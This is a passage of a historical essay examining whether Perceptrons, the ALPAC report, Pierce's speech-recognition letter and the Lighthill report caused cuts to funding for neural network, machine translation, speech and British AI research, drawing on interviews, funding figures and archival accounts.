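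Both officials had a stake in this account. Denicoff stayed at ONR until the early 1980s and sometimes funded AI projects jointly with ARPA, so by 1989 he was explaining why he and his colleagues had not backed an approach that was now succeeding. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, had described the funding differently in July 1971, at a tribute to Rosenblatt, who had died that month. He said that only a few years before, Rosenblatt had enjoyed "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants", but that most of it had disappeared within a few years.

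Both accounts can be true, because failing to win a larger grant is different from losing existing grants. Denicoff's evidence shows that the book was not the reason Rosenblatt failed to get his big machine. O'Brien's evidence suggests that Rosenblatt lost a good deal of existing support at the end of the 1960s, close enough to publication that the book could have contributed. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 rule that tied military research to military needs. O'Brien's figure may also include Rosenblatt's other work, which by then included experiments on memory in rats and a search for planets around other stars. Olazaran found it difficult to establish when the cut took place, and without yearly budgets it remains unclear how much the book contributed to it.

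All three projects faced the same unsolved technical problem, which was how to train several layers. Rosenblatt included it in a list of fifteen open questions in 1962. Nils Nilsson of SRI wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed, and Rosen said everybody was aware of the problem. Researchers who were stuck had reason to leave, and funders who saw little progress had reason to stop paying, whether or not anyone proved theorems about the difficulty. The same poor results also prompted the book. Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert started work on it because the machines did not seem to be making progress.

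### The critics before the book

The critique began before Perceptrons was published in 1969, so counting only from that year understates its effect. Minsky and Rosenblatt had argued at conferences since the late 1950s. In 1961, Minsky's survey "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" argued that randomly wired networks could probably never recognise certain classes of figures, such as those with two separate parts. After Papert arrived at MIT in 1963, he and Minsky began looking for proofs of what they already believed, and some of the proofs took years. Neural network researchers confirmed to Olazaran that many of the book's arguments had already harmed the field by the mid-1960s.

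The critics also meant to affect funding. Minsky complained in 1989 that perceptron researchers had been seeking money for bigger machines. Papert wrote in 1988 that part of the motivation for the book was seeing "funding and research energy" wasted on misleading attempts at practical applications. In the same essay, he conceded that he was not a neutral observer of this history. Both men worked at one of the laboratories that ARPA funded most generously.

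Some funders certainly heard the objections. Thirty years later, Yovits was still annoyed that people at MIT had disparaged everything Rosenblatt did and much of what ONR did to support him. Yet he had kept funding Rosenblatt. His case rules out the claim that officials were independent of the critics because they had not heard the objections, but it also shows that hearing them was not enough to make ONR stop.

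The critics' influence is easier to trace at SRI. Minsky advised the institute a couple of times and knew Minos well. When the group changed direction, it hired his former student Bertram Raphael, who taught the others LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen also recalled that selling the robot project to ARPA took up to two years, partly because some of the people the group had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew SRI's background. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably had a good deal of influence on the group's change of direction.

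That seems right, but it barely supports the claim about the book. Rosen described the influence of a well-placed rival who argued in person, advised the laboratory and trained its new staff. Minsky would still have been doing all of this if *Perceptrons* had never been published. The 1961 survey is a better candidate for a published critique that affected funding at SRI. But we would want some sign that Army officials had read it before they let the contract end, and the researchers' own explanation, that they were getting nowhere, is enough to account for the decision.

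### Minsky's boast and Block's reply

Minsky himself told the New Yorker in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those", and that ten years then passed without another significant paper on the subject. Neural networks were still out of favour in 1981, so the claim reflected well on him.

It also fits badly with other things Minsky said. In the book, he and Papert guessed that perhaps a hundred groups were working on perceptrons, but in 1989 he spoke of maybe thousands of projects. He also told Olazaran in the 1989 interview that "the perceptron project was really dead" when SRI took up symbolic methods in the mid-1960s. If it was dead by 1966, the book could not have stopped it in 1969. The later version also suited him, since by 1989 many people blamed him for holding back a successful field.

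Stephen Grossberg's testimony suggests a real effect of a different kind, a climate in which work on neural networks won little respect. Grossberg worked in the field throughout the period and taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975. In 1989 he wrote that everyone who had managed to stay in the field could attest to the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility, and he described their attitude to his own discoveries as intellectual indifference combined with political enmity. He was a rival with a grievance, but he had also worked at the same university as them. He blamed their active campaigning at least as much as their theorems.

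Few people answered the book. The closest thing to an official reply was a 1970 review by David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt. Block mainly objected that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the "final structure". He said the simple perceptron had only ever been a first step. Rosenblatt's side had studied it because it was the easiest case, and regarded machines with more layers, feedback and cross-connections as the typical ones.

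Block also denied that parity and connectedness were fair tests. People cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots, nor can they easily see which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception, so a machine that failed where people fail suited his purpose. This is a good answer for a theory of the brain, but it is much less useful to someone asking the Defense Department to fund a machine that reads aerial photographs, where a program that counts correctly is more useful than one with human weaknesses.

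Block could only point to papers on multilayer networks and say that the networks' capabilities were mostly unexplored. He had no training procedure for them, so he could not refute the judgement that the extension to multiple layers was sterile. The lack of a stronger reply does not prove the book's force, because most researchers had already left the field and few remained to write one. Widrow, who thought the results irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had studied, had by then moved on to antennas. The SRI researchers were working within symbolic AI, on a project that ARPA funded.

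### A verdict on the whole approach

Olazaran explains the episode using the idea of closure from the sociology of science. Scientists can in principle go on disputing any result, so a controversy closes when one side no longer has the people, money and equipment to keep defending its interpretation. On his account, symbolic AI was close to winning by about 1965. It had ARPA's support and privileged access to digital computers, which were improving fast, while the early neural machines relied on adjustable analogue parts that were falling behind. *Perceptrons* was the final step in closing the controversy. Its theorems covered only single-layer machines, but researchers took them as a verdict on neural networks in general, and with no strong opponents left, that reading prevailed.

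Papert later agreed that the book had been misread. He wrote that the AI community had treated it as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad", but claimed that more than half of it reported surprising things that perceptrons could do. His remark is self-serving, since it shifts the blame to readers even though he and Minsky had used the word "sterile" themselves.

Olazaran argues in his thesis that the book played a real but late role, which had more to do with credibility than with budgets. He explains well why a theorem about one layer could discredit machines with three. He accounts less well for technical failure, because his method treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of the controversy, so that superiority cannot explain how the controversy ended. Yet three groups with different machines had all stalled at the same point, which would have discouraged a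 funder even if the critics had lost every debate.

In *Perceptron*, a critical biography of Rosenblatt combined with poetry, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) stay closer to the popular story. They say that *Perceptrons* and the Mansfield Amendment, both from 1969, slowed research. But they too find that Rosenblatt had begun to turn to other subjects by the mid-1960s, and much of the harm they attribute to *Perceptrons* was to his reputation. Minsky and Papert dismissed most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and dealt only with the simplest machines, although Rosenblatt had published on networks of four and five layers years before. For decades afterwards, many people assumed he had never imagined anything more complicated than a single layer.

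At the other extreme, The Open University connects the book with massive cuts to almost every area of AI funded by the American government. But Minsky and Papert were defending symbolic AI, and their argument gave officials no reason to cut it.

### New researchers and the 1970s

By 1969 there were few neural network grants left to cancel, so the book could more easily discourage future applicants than end existing funding. A student choosing a thesis topic in 1972 could read in a famous book that the simple machines were hopeless and that two leading authorities expected the complicated ones to be no better.

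Some later events fit this picture. Olazaran found that activity in neural networks fell to its lowest level after the controversy closed, and that the people who continued worked in isolation. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of any specific competing hypothesis about how intelligence works as part of the main evidence for their approach. The decline of neural networks had by then become an argument for symbolic AI. The British researcher David Marr, who had published mathematical models of the brain around 1970, turned to machine vision in the symbolic tradition and became one of its leading figures. He said he changed direction because explanations in terms of nerve cells left out what the system was meant to compute. *Perceptrons* had raised a different objection, so his move is better evidence of the general climate than of the book's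 influence.

Minsky's claim about ten empty years is certainly too strong. Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw and Teuvo Kohonen in Europe, Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, and Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States all worked on neural networks or closely related subjects in the 1970s. Most of this work was in neuroscience and psychology, with much less in AI. Neural network research survived by moving to fields where proposals did not have to compete with symbolic AI.

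Olazaran reports that work related to neural networks stayed relatively strong in Europe while it shrank in the United States, even though Europeans could read the same book. If the theorems alone had put people off, they should have done so in both places. The American decline seems to have depended on local conditions as well, above all on a rival community that had influence with the largest funder. The comparison is imperfect, since many of the Europeans were trying to understand the brain and had less reason to care whether a perceptron could detect that a figure was connected.

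How much the book delayed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s depends on what the field still needed. One thing it lacked was a way to train networks with several layers. In 1962, Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that used errors at the output to guide changes to earlier layers, but he could not make it work properly. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, Paul Werbos developed a working method in his doctoral research in the 1970s. It became well known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams independently developed it in the 1980s.

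A solution to the field's central problem therefore existed for about a decade before most researchers noticed it. Someone would probably have picked it up sooner if more people had been looking, and *Perceptrons* had given them a respectable reason not to look. Cheaper computers also helped the revival, and a change of opinion in 1969 would not have made them arrive earlier. The book probably lengthened the wait, but it was only partly responsible, because the field had already lost two of its three main groups and had few teachers left to recruit the students the book might have discouraged.

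## Did the ALPAC report end American machine translation research?

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published the best-known critique of machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the report ended substantial American funding for the field for some twenty years. The field's funders had requested the committee, whereas Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons* on their own initiative, and no official at ONR or ARPA had to read it.

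### Why the agencies wanted advice

American agencies funded machine translation mainly to read Russian documents, especially scientific ones. Kay (1973) recalls in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* that many researchers in the late 1950s and early 1960s won large sums by promising high-quality automatic translation within a very few years.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work on machine translation full time, attacked that promise in 1960. According to Hirst's (2013) summary in *Computational Linguistics*, Bar-Hillel thought that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible, because choosing between the meanings of a word often takes general knowledge that a computer could not have. To translate "the box is in the pen", for example, a translator has to know that a box can fit into a child's playpen but not into a writing pen.

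Kay mentions that senior civil servants and military officers were also displeased with the poor value they had received. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been the main funder of a large project at Georgetown University, and its last grant there ran out in March 1963. That October, the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), acting also for the CIA and the Defense Department, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The ALPAC report was therefore a commissioned review, like the Lighthill report, and the funders had doubts before it was written.

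The committee first met in April 1964. Its chairman was John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. Winfred Lehmann, who led the translation project at the University of Texas, gave evidence but thought the effort pointless. Decades later he still remembered "the sneer on Pierce's face".

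Pierce sent the finished report to the Academy on 20 August 1965. He wrote in an accompanying letter that the evidence had led all the members to the same conclusions, although Hays later claimed to have dissented. The Academy did not publish the report until November 1966, and the agencies could easily have learned its conclusions in the fifteen months before publication.

### Quality, speed and cost

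ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two possible reasons for supporting machine translation research. The work could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it could clearly promise to save money, improve performance or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefits and judged the work by those, so a project could produce good science and still fail the test.

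The committee first examined the need for translation and found that human translators could meet nearly all of it. About 500 translators had registered for work in Washington, but no agency there was looking for a full-time one. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. So even a good translating machine would have had to be cheaper or faster than the translators already available.

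The Air Force's machine translations took an average of 109 days to reach the reader, while the translation service could return 50 pages in 15 days. Human editing and production caused most of the delay, and the computer caused little of it. The committee estimated that readers needed twice as long for unedited machine output as for a good human translation. Once it counted the readers' time, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The psychologist John Carroll ran an experiment comparing human and machine translations, and the committee concluded from it that unedited output was mostly decipherable but sometimes wrong, and slow and painful to read.

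Some of the evidence was less fair. The committee printed samples from four recent systems next to twelve sentences from a demonstration that Georgetown and IBM had given in January 1954, and remarked that the older translations were more readable. But the 1954 program handled only a small set of sentences chosen for it. The later systems had to translate unprepared scientific text, and two of the four were still prototypes. The committee also asked 22 translators to correct machine output. Eight found this harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the only translator quoted at length in the main text disliked the work.

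Hutchins criticises this use of the evidence but still thinks the committee was right to be sceptical, since the translations were poor and not worth the money spent on them. A more serious objection is that ALPAC considered only the American government's need to read Russian. A company that had to publish manuals in six languages would have judged the same machines differently.

### Funding before the report

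Several projects had ended before the committee could have influenced them. Those at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan stopped in 1962, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Harvard University's project ended in 1964, the year the committee first met.

The report's most quoted figure is the $20 million the government had spent on machine translation and related subjects in about ten years. An appendix, the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, gives the exact total as $19.8 million, 60% of it from the Defense Department. Hutchins thinks American research on translation received only about $12–13 million. The official total includes $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider directly related to translation, as well as about $100,000 for a British group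 and the cost of ALPAC itself. The largest correction is for computer equipment, which may have taken up to two thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million.

The appendix also gives the armed services' spending by year and the date of every NSF grant. Without conferences and the committee's own costs, the totals for each fiscal year (July to June) were as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Defense Department | NSF | Total |
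|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 1962 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1963 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1964 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 1965 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The CIA gave Georgetown another $1.1 million between July 1960 and March 1963.

Funding fell by more than 60% in fiscal 1965, which ended sixteen months before the report came out. Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, wrote that the agencies had grown more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had reduced their spending. His account fits the CIA's withdrawal from Georgetown, but NSF's grants rose every year until 1964, so Bar-Hillel's critique had evidently not deterred NSF.

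The fall in 1965 may also exaggerate the loss of confidence. The Air Force's spending jumped from $0.6 million to $2.0 million in fiscal 1964, and it put a large translating machine, the Mark II, into full operation in 1964. Spending may have dropped partly because the Air Force had finished paying for equipment. The last NSF grant in the appendix dates from 11 June 1965, but NSF had made some of its larger grants in the last week of June in each of the three previous years, so the 1965 figure may be incomplete. Some of the 1964 grants may also have covered more than one year.

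The decision to commission the ALPAC review could have lowered funding before the committee had written its conclusions. An agency that has asked for advice has good reason to hold back new grants until the advice arrives, and fiscal 1965 began less than three months after the committee's first meeting.

### Funding after the report

The appendix stops in 1965, so the evidence for later years comes from histories of particular projects and researchers' recollections. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at Texas until 1975. The Air Force used its Mark II translation system daily until 1970, then installed a newer one, SYSTRAN. The Air Force cannot have accepted that machine translation was useless, though running a translation system is not the same as funding research.

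Researchers described a much more complete collapse. Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*, writes that funding was "abruptly cut off" in response to the committee, although he also says that some support continued, and his own project lasted another nine years. Kay wrote that for almost ten years anyone proposing work on language and computers could expect "swift and categorical refusal". But he was writing only seven years after the report, which he misdated to 1963. Some work was also funded in that period. In 1970 NASA commissioned William Woods and his colleagues to build a system that could answer geologists' typed English questions about Moon rocks. Still, Kay worked in the field and is probably right that refusals were common.

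The report also affected how researchers saw the subject. In 1968 the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics dropped "Machine Translation" from its name. Jonathan Slocum, who took over the Texas project in 1979, had trained in language processing without learning much about machine translation. In *Later Years*, he describes presenting his first paper on the subject in 1980, when a married couple screamed at him for the whole question period.

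We cannot use foreign funding to judge what American agencies would have done without the ALPAC report, even though the report considered only American needs. Hirst reports that many projects also closed in Europe and the Soviet Union, while Hutchins stresses that Europe and Japan made progress as the United States fell behind. The foreign closures may mean that the report influenced funders who had never asked for it, or that the same poor results disappointed them.

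### The increase that never came

ALPAC recommended that the government fund other work, including studies of translation quality, cost and delays, and better dictionaries and other aids for human translators. In March 1966 another Academy committee reviewed the report and feared that officials who read it in isolation would also stop supporting computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. Pierce was therefore asked what that field needed. He proposed four or five centres at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, totalling $2.5 million to $3 million, and named NSF as the most reasonable source. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the reviewing committee, passed on the proposal in a letter printed at the front of the report.

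The increase apparently never came. Kay says the agencies acted on none of the positive recommendations, and Slocum says they reduced or eliminated funding for language processing in general. Neither gives figures, and Slocum learned the history years later. But the proposal would have required about 1.5 times what NSF had spent on machine translation and related work in its highest-spending year, and people in the field would have found an increase that large hard to miss.

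The agencies thus seem to have followed only the advice that saved money, which suggests that they used the report as a justification. But they may also have passed over the advice to spend more because it was weaker. Brooks noted that his committee had not compared the proposal with NSF's other programmes and was passing it on as information. Separate budgets may also have mattered, since an Air Force cut to translation research would not give NSF more to spend on linguistics.

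Officials may also not have distinguished between the two fields. Most of the language processing they had paid for was machine translation, and many of the same people did both. In that case the report damaged computational linguistics against its authors' wishes, as the reviewing committee had feared. This would make the report a more important cause, because officials who only wanted an excuse to stop machine translation would have had no need to cut the rest.

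### The cut and the long wait

Hutchins calls the report's impact undeniable but in some respects exaggerated. Some cut would probably have come without the report, because the systems were not improving. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years. In 1971, about when it should have arrived, Wallace Sinaiko had the Air Force's new system translate a Russian paper that the Mark II had translated in 1964. The new system left 2.3% of the words untranslated, up from 1.2%, and offered alternative meanings for 5.3%, down from 6.3%. An editor had to change about 35% of the new system's words, and editing went at about 400 words an hour, slower than translators worked without a machine. The test was small and informal and used only one paper, but it gave officials little reason to regret the cuts.

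Progress was slow partly because few researchers had funding. The report probably made the cut deeper and delayed the return of funding. The clearest case is NSF, whose grants had risen until the year ALPAC first met. Lehmann says that NSF then gave machine translation no further attention until 1985.

Poor results can explain the first ten years of that gap better than the last ten. Participants in a 1976 seminar sponsored by the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service were cautiously optimistic about machine translation. In 1978 the German company Siemens revived the Texas project, and in 1984 Slocum's team delivered a full prototype for production use. So for several years Siemens paid for work in Texas that NSF was ignoring. Siemens had commercial uses for translation that NSF did not, but the field's reputation after ALPAC probably also contributed to NSF's lack of interest.

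### Pierce and speech recognition at Bell Labs

In 1969 Pierce, this time writing alone, criticised speech recognition research in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He argued that people hear much less than they think and fill in the rest from memory and context, so a machine could transcribe general speech only if it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

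Pierce also objected to the way researchers worked. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) quotes his complaint that most of them behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He called their work "an experience, not an experiment" because, he said, they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody gained reliable knowledge.

According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, this criticism led people to judge speech recognition research pointless and stopped the work at Bell Labs. Furui, who joined the laboratories of the Japanese telephone company NTT in 1970, says the work resumed several years later, when NTT sent the researcher Fumitada Itakura to Bell.

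Lyle, in *John Robinson Pierce Oral History Interview*, records that Pierce rose to executive director of Bell's Research-Communications Principles Division. An executive of that rank could press for an end to the research without publishing anything, so the work would probably have stopped even without the letter. Pierce joined Bell in 1936 and stayed for thirty-five years, so he left in about 1971, and the gap probably lasted until after his departure. That also suggests that his authority mattered more than his argument, which was still in print after he left.

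Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, because most other American companies and academic researchers either stayed out of speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary. But he was writing an obituary of Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972 and led its attempt to transcribe general dictation, and Jelinek's achievement looks more impressive if few others were attempting anything as ambitious. Outside Bell, Pierce could only try to persuade funders, and large ones supported speech recognition anyway. IBM backed Jelinek's group, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA had started a speech programme in 1971, at $3 million a year, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee.

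## Did the Lighthill report cut British AI funding?

People who worked in British AI in the 1970s tend to blame the Lighthill report for the loss of their funding. Alan Bundy, who came to the University of Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it led to drastic cuts across the world. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, limits the claim to Britain, where money for basic AI research "dried up quickly as a result".

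Like the ALPAC report, the Lighthill report was a commissioned review. But the Science Research Council (SRC) commissioned it from one man who had never worked in AI, instead of a committee. The SRC was also the main funder of science in British universities, so a researcher it turned down had few other places to apply.

### A divided department

The most important British centre for AI was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had started a small group in 1963. Three years later a large SRC grant paid for a full department, which Michie shared with the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) explains that Michie was looking for design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins hoped that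 computer models would shed light on how the human mind works.

They soon fell out, partly over administrative work and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970, and the university divided the department into separate units under a steering committee. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, says that the SRC learned of the discord and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Howe had taken over Gregory's group, so he knew about the quarrel first-hand.

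The SRC had other worries too. Bushell mentions a lack of promised results and the price of the American computers that British groups were asking for. The official reason, according to Lighthill, was that the council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Whichever reason mattered most, the SRC had doubts about AI before Lighthill began.

### The commission

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses Lighthill's and Michie's papers to reconstruct how the report was commissioned. In September 1971 the SRC's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill, then a professor of mathematics at Cambridge and an authority on fluid flow. Flowers asked him for an appreciation of AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs" (quoted in Harper and Powell, 2009, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill*). Agar also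 found that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent.

Lighthill charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day and submitted his report in March 1972. Flowers sent the council his own submission, and Michie obtained the first 35 pages through a leak. In August 1972 Michie wrote a detailed critique of Lighthill's report.

The public saw the report only in early 1973, but the SRC knew Lighthill's conclusions a year earlier and had given him guidance before he wrote them. The publication date is therefore too late to use for judging whether the report came before a cut.

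The version published in *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, also leaves out everything Lighthill had written about particular British research. He made no costed recommendations and left detailed decisions to the SRC's boards. Because the public text doesn't specify which British grants should end, it is hard to check whether the council followed his advice.

### Automation, robots and the nervous system

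Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | To replace people in particular tasks | Reading printed characters, translation, assembling products | Some respectable results, but fewer than researchers had hoped |
| B, bridge or building robots | To imitate human abilities and so link A and C | Robots with a camera and a hand, chess programs, stacking blocks | Very discouraging, with no good case for the link |
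| C, computer-based study of the central nervous system | To explain how brains and minds work | Models of memory, vision and language | Some respectable results, mostly useful to psychology |

Lighthill saw no reason to treat AI as a single field unless robots and similar projects connected automation with the study of the brain. Without that connection, engineers could judge the automation work, and biologists and psychologists could judge the brain models.

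Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has n options at each of r steps faces nʳ possible sequences. With ten options, six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a trillion, so faster computers soon stop helping. Lighthill thought programs avoided this problem only when their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He saw little hope for the general-purpose programs that many robot researchers wanted.

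One recent success did not fit Lighthill's critique well. Terry Winograd of MIT had written a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table and follow instructions to move them. Lighthill admired the program, but he counted it mainly as a contribution to the study of human language and doubted that its method would work in a larger world.

Agar points out that Michie had divided the field in much the same way in his own report for the SRC in the mid-1960s. That report showed advanced computing and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, with a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

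### A forecast addressed to the funder

Lighthill expected AI to break up over the following twenty-five years, with automation moving closer to engineering and brain models closer to biology and psychology. He wrote that continued failure in the bridge category might bring a "progressive loss of prestige, from which a diminution of funding will ultimately follow".

Lighthill was writing for the organisation that controlled most AI research funding in Britain. If its members withheld grants because they expected robot research to decline, the research would decline in Britain whatever it might otherwise have achieved.

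The report could less easily have made its scientific forecast come true. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times as large as the British one, so the SRC could not have held back robotics worldwide by denying Edinburgh funds. Yet progress was slow everywhere. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam, a former civil servant, compared the predictions with later results and found that general machine vision was still out of reach. Industry used specialised robots for jobs such as welding and spraying paint. Lam thought that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Even without the report, then, the SRC would probably have been disappointed with general-purpose robots for many years.

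Lam also had a theory about how the report influenced people, drawn from serving on a government research board and a jury during the same period. He noticed that in both groups, members who had no opinion of their own were grateful to anyone who offered a strong one, and the group formed its judgement around it. He believed that without Lighthill, the scientific establishment would have gone on wavering about AI and making somewhat random decisions, and some proposals that failed after 1973 would have succeeded.

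According to Lam, the report had the most effect on the great majority who had not read it and knew only that it was unfavourable. This would explain how a report that approved of two categories out of three could damage all of AI. His explanation is plausible, but he was describing a different board, so it provides no direct evidence that the same thing happened at the SRC.

### The replies

The SRC printed four replies with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland of the University of Sussex wrote the fullest defence of category B, and said the B should stand for basic research. He described its purpose as discovering what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they occur in animals or have industrial uses. He argued that most of AI's new ideas had come from this work, including the programming languages that researchers in automation and psychology relied on.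 If the SRC stopped funding it, he warned, those researchers would run short of ideas and trained people.

Sutherland was much less complimentary about British research. He said that little of the country's basic AI work was first class and much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, immediately. Instead, he recommended that the council send young researchers to America, buy a suitable American computer, and support any really capable individual for five to seven years. An official who wanted to refuse Edinburgh's applications could have quoted Sutherland almost as easily as Lighthill.

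Michie objected that "building robots" was a misleading name for the field. He argued that robots were test equipment, like wind tunnels, and that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft engineering with the study of bird flight. He hoped AI would find a comparable theory of intelligence. He also complained that Lighthill had only read the publications of the leading Americans in his list of fifty sources and had not consulted them. Michie was defending his own laboratory, but the complaint has some force against a report that described results from robot laboratories around the world as "all disenchanting".

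The other two replies the SRC received strengthened Lighthill's case. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and called AI "a rather pernicious label", but thought it would be disastrous to refuse support to everything that carried it. Longuet-Higgins, who had co-founded the department with Michie, criticised Michie's programme. He wrote that AI's main scientific value was in explaining human thought, and he had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research but none for robots as technology.

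John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of AI, replied separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that Lighthill's categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application or animal. He wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". But he also called AI research only moderately successful and complained that many papers reported what a computer had done without explaining how.

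### Pretext or conviction

Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, says that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the SRC already favoured the cut when it commissioned the report.

Agar agrees that the SRC steered Lighthill, but he also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory with 8,000 staff. He delayed his famous 1952 paper on jet engine noise by sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers could follow it. He would probably have disliked abstract robot research without any prompting from the SRC, so his opinion seems sincere, though the SRC may have chosen him because of it. Agar mentions the common view that Lighthill's criticisms were a major cause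 of the slowdown in AI research, but his article is mainly about why Lighthill made them.

The sociologist James Fleck, whose 1982 study Agar cites, put more weight on the hierarchy of academic disciplines and on quarrels at Edinburgh. The AI groups there had many talented researchers, received a lot of publicity, and did far more research than teaching, which departments with heavy teaching duties resented. The reorganised department offered its first undergraduate course in 1974–75, which gives Fleck some support because the earlier departments had taught only postgraduates.

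In a letter of November 1982, Lighthill said that the changes following his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, because the main work could proceed "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He had an obvious interest in claiming a good result, but the outcome he described, Michie's removal from the centre of British AI, is close to the purpose that Haigh attributes to the SRC.

These accounts are compatible. The SRC may have wanted grounds for cutting one troublesome laboratory and received a sincere attack on a whole branch of AI. Officials and academics who knew nothing of the quarrel then had a reason to doubt other proposals. If so, the report mainly justified cuts to Michie's funding that the SRC already wanted, but it helped cause the cuts to other AI researchers.

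### Advice that the council did not follow

In 1972 the SRC also received a more favourable assessment of AI than Lighthill's. Its computing committee had asked a panel of computer specialists about long-range research, and according to Michie the panel recommended special encouragement for machine-oriented AI, including robots. Lighthill's view prevailed, but if officials had simply been following expert advice, the panel should have had at least as much influence as an outsider who had spent two months on the subject. The choice suggests that the council was already leaning against Michie's kind of AI.

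The panel may also have argued its case poorly. Longuet-Higgins mocked it for grouping unrelated topics as machine intelligence merely because none seemed to require the study of human thought. By that standard, he said, analytical chemistry would also qualify. An undecided council member could have found Lighthill more convincing.

American researchers tried and failed to change the decision in 1973. Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers on 16 May, and Charles Rosen, who had led SRI's move from neural networks to robots, wrote on 1 June. The letters arrived more than a year after Lighthill had submitted his report and came from people whose own field was under attack, so even an open-minded chairman might have ignored them. Still, Flowers could hardly have believed that the leading specialists agreed with Lighthill.

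Before his report on AI, Lighthill had criticised another field, nuclear fusion. In 1966 he sat on a panel that reviewed fusion research at the Culham Laboratory for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. He and Frank Jones, an electronics executive, wrote a minority report against the programme. In 1967 the government decided to cut Culham's budget by about half over five years.

Lighthill's criticism of fusion research was thus followed by a cut even though most of his fellow reviewers had not joined him. Ministers may have found the minority report persuasive, but a government that wanted to save money could have made the cut whatever the panel said. The SRC may have been in a similar position with AI. The comparison is imperfect because fusion depended on a large government laboratory, while AI depended on university grants. The fusion review does show that Lighthill was already on record as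 a critic of expensive research with distant benefits when Flowers chose him.

### What Edinburgh lost and kept

The university carried out its own review after the Lighthill report. A committee under Norman Feather reported in 1974 and recommended that Edinburgh keep AI research but reorganise it. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, a specialist in automated reasoning, and gave Michie a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. Howe attributes the Feather review to continuing tensions between the senior staff, so some reorganisation would probably have come without Lighthill.

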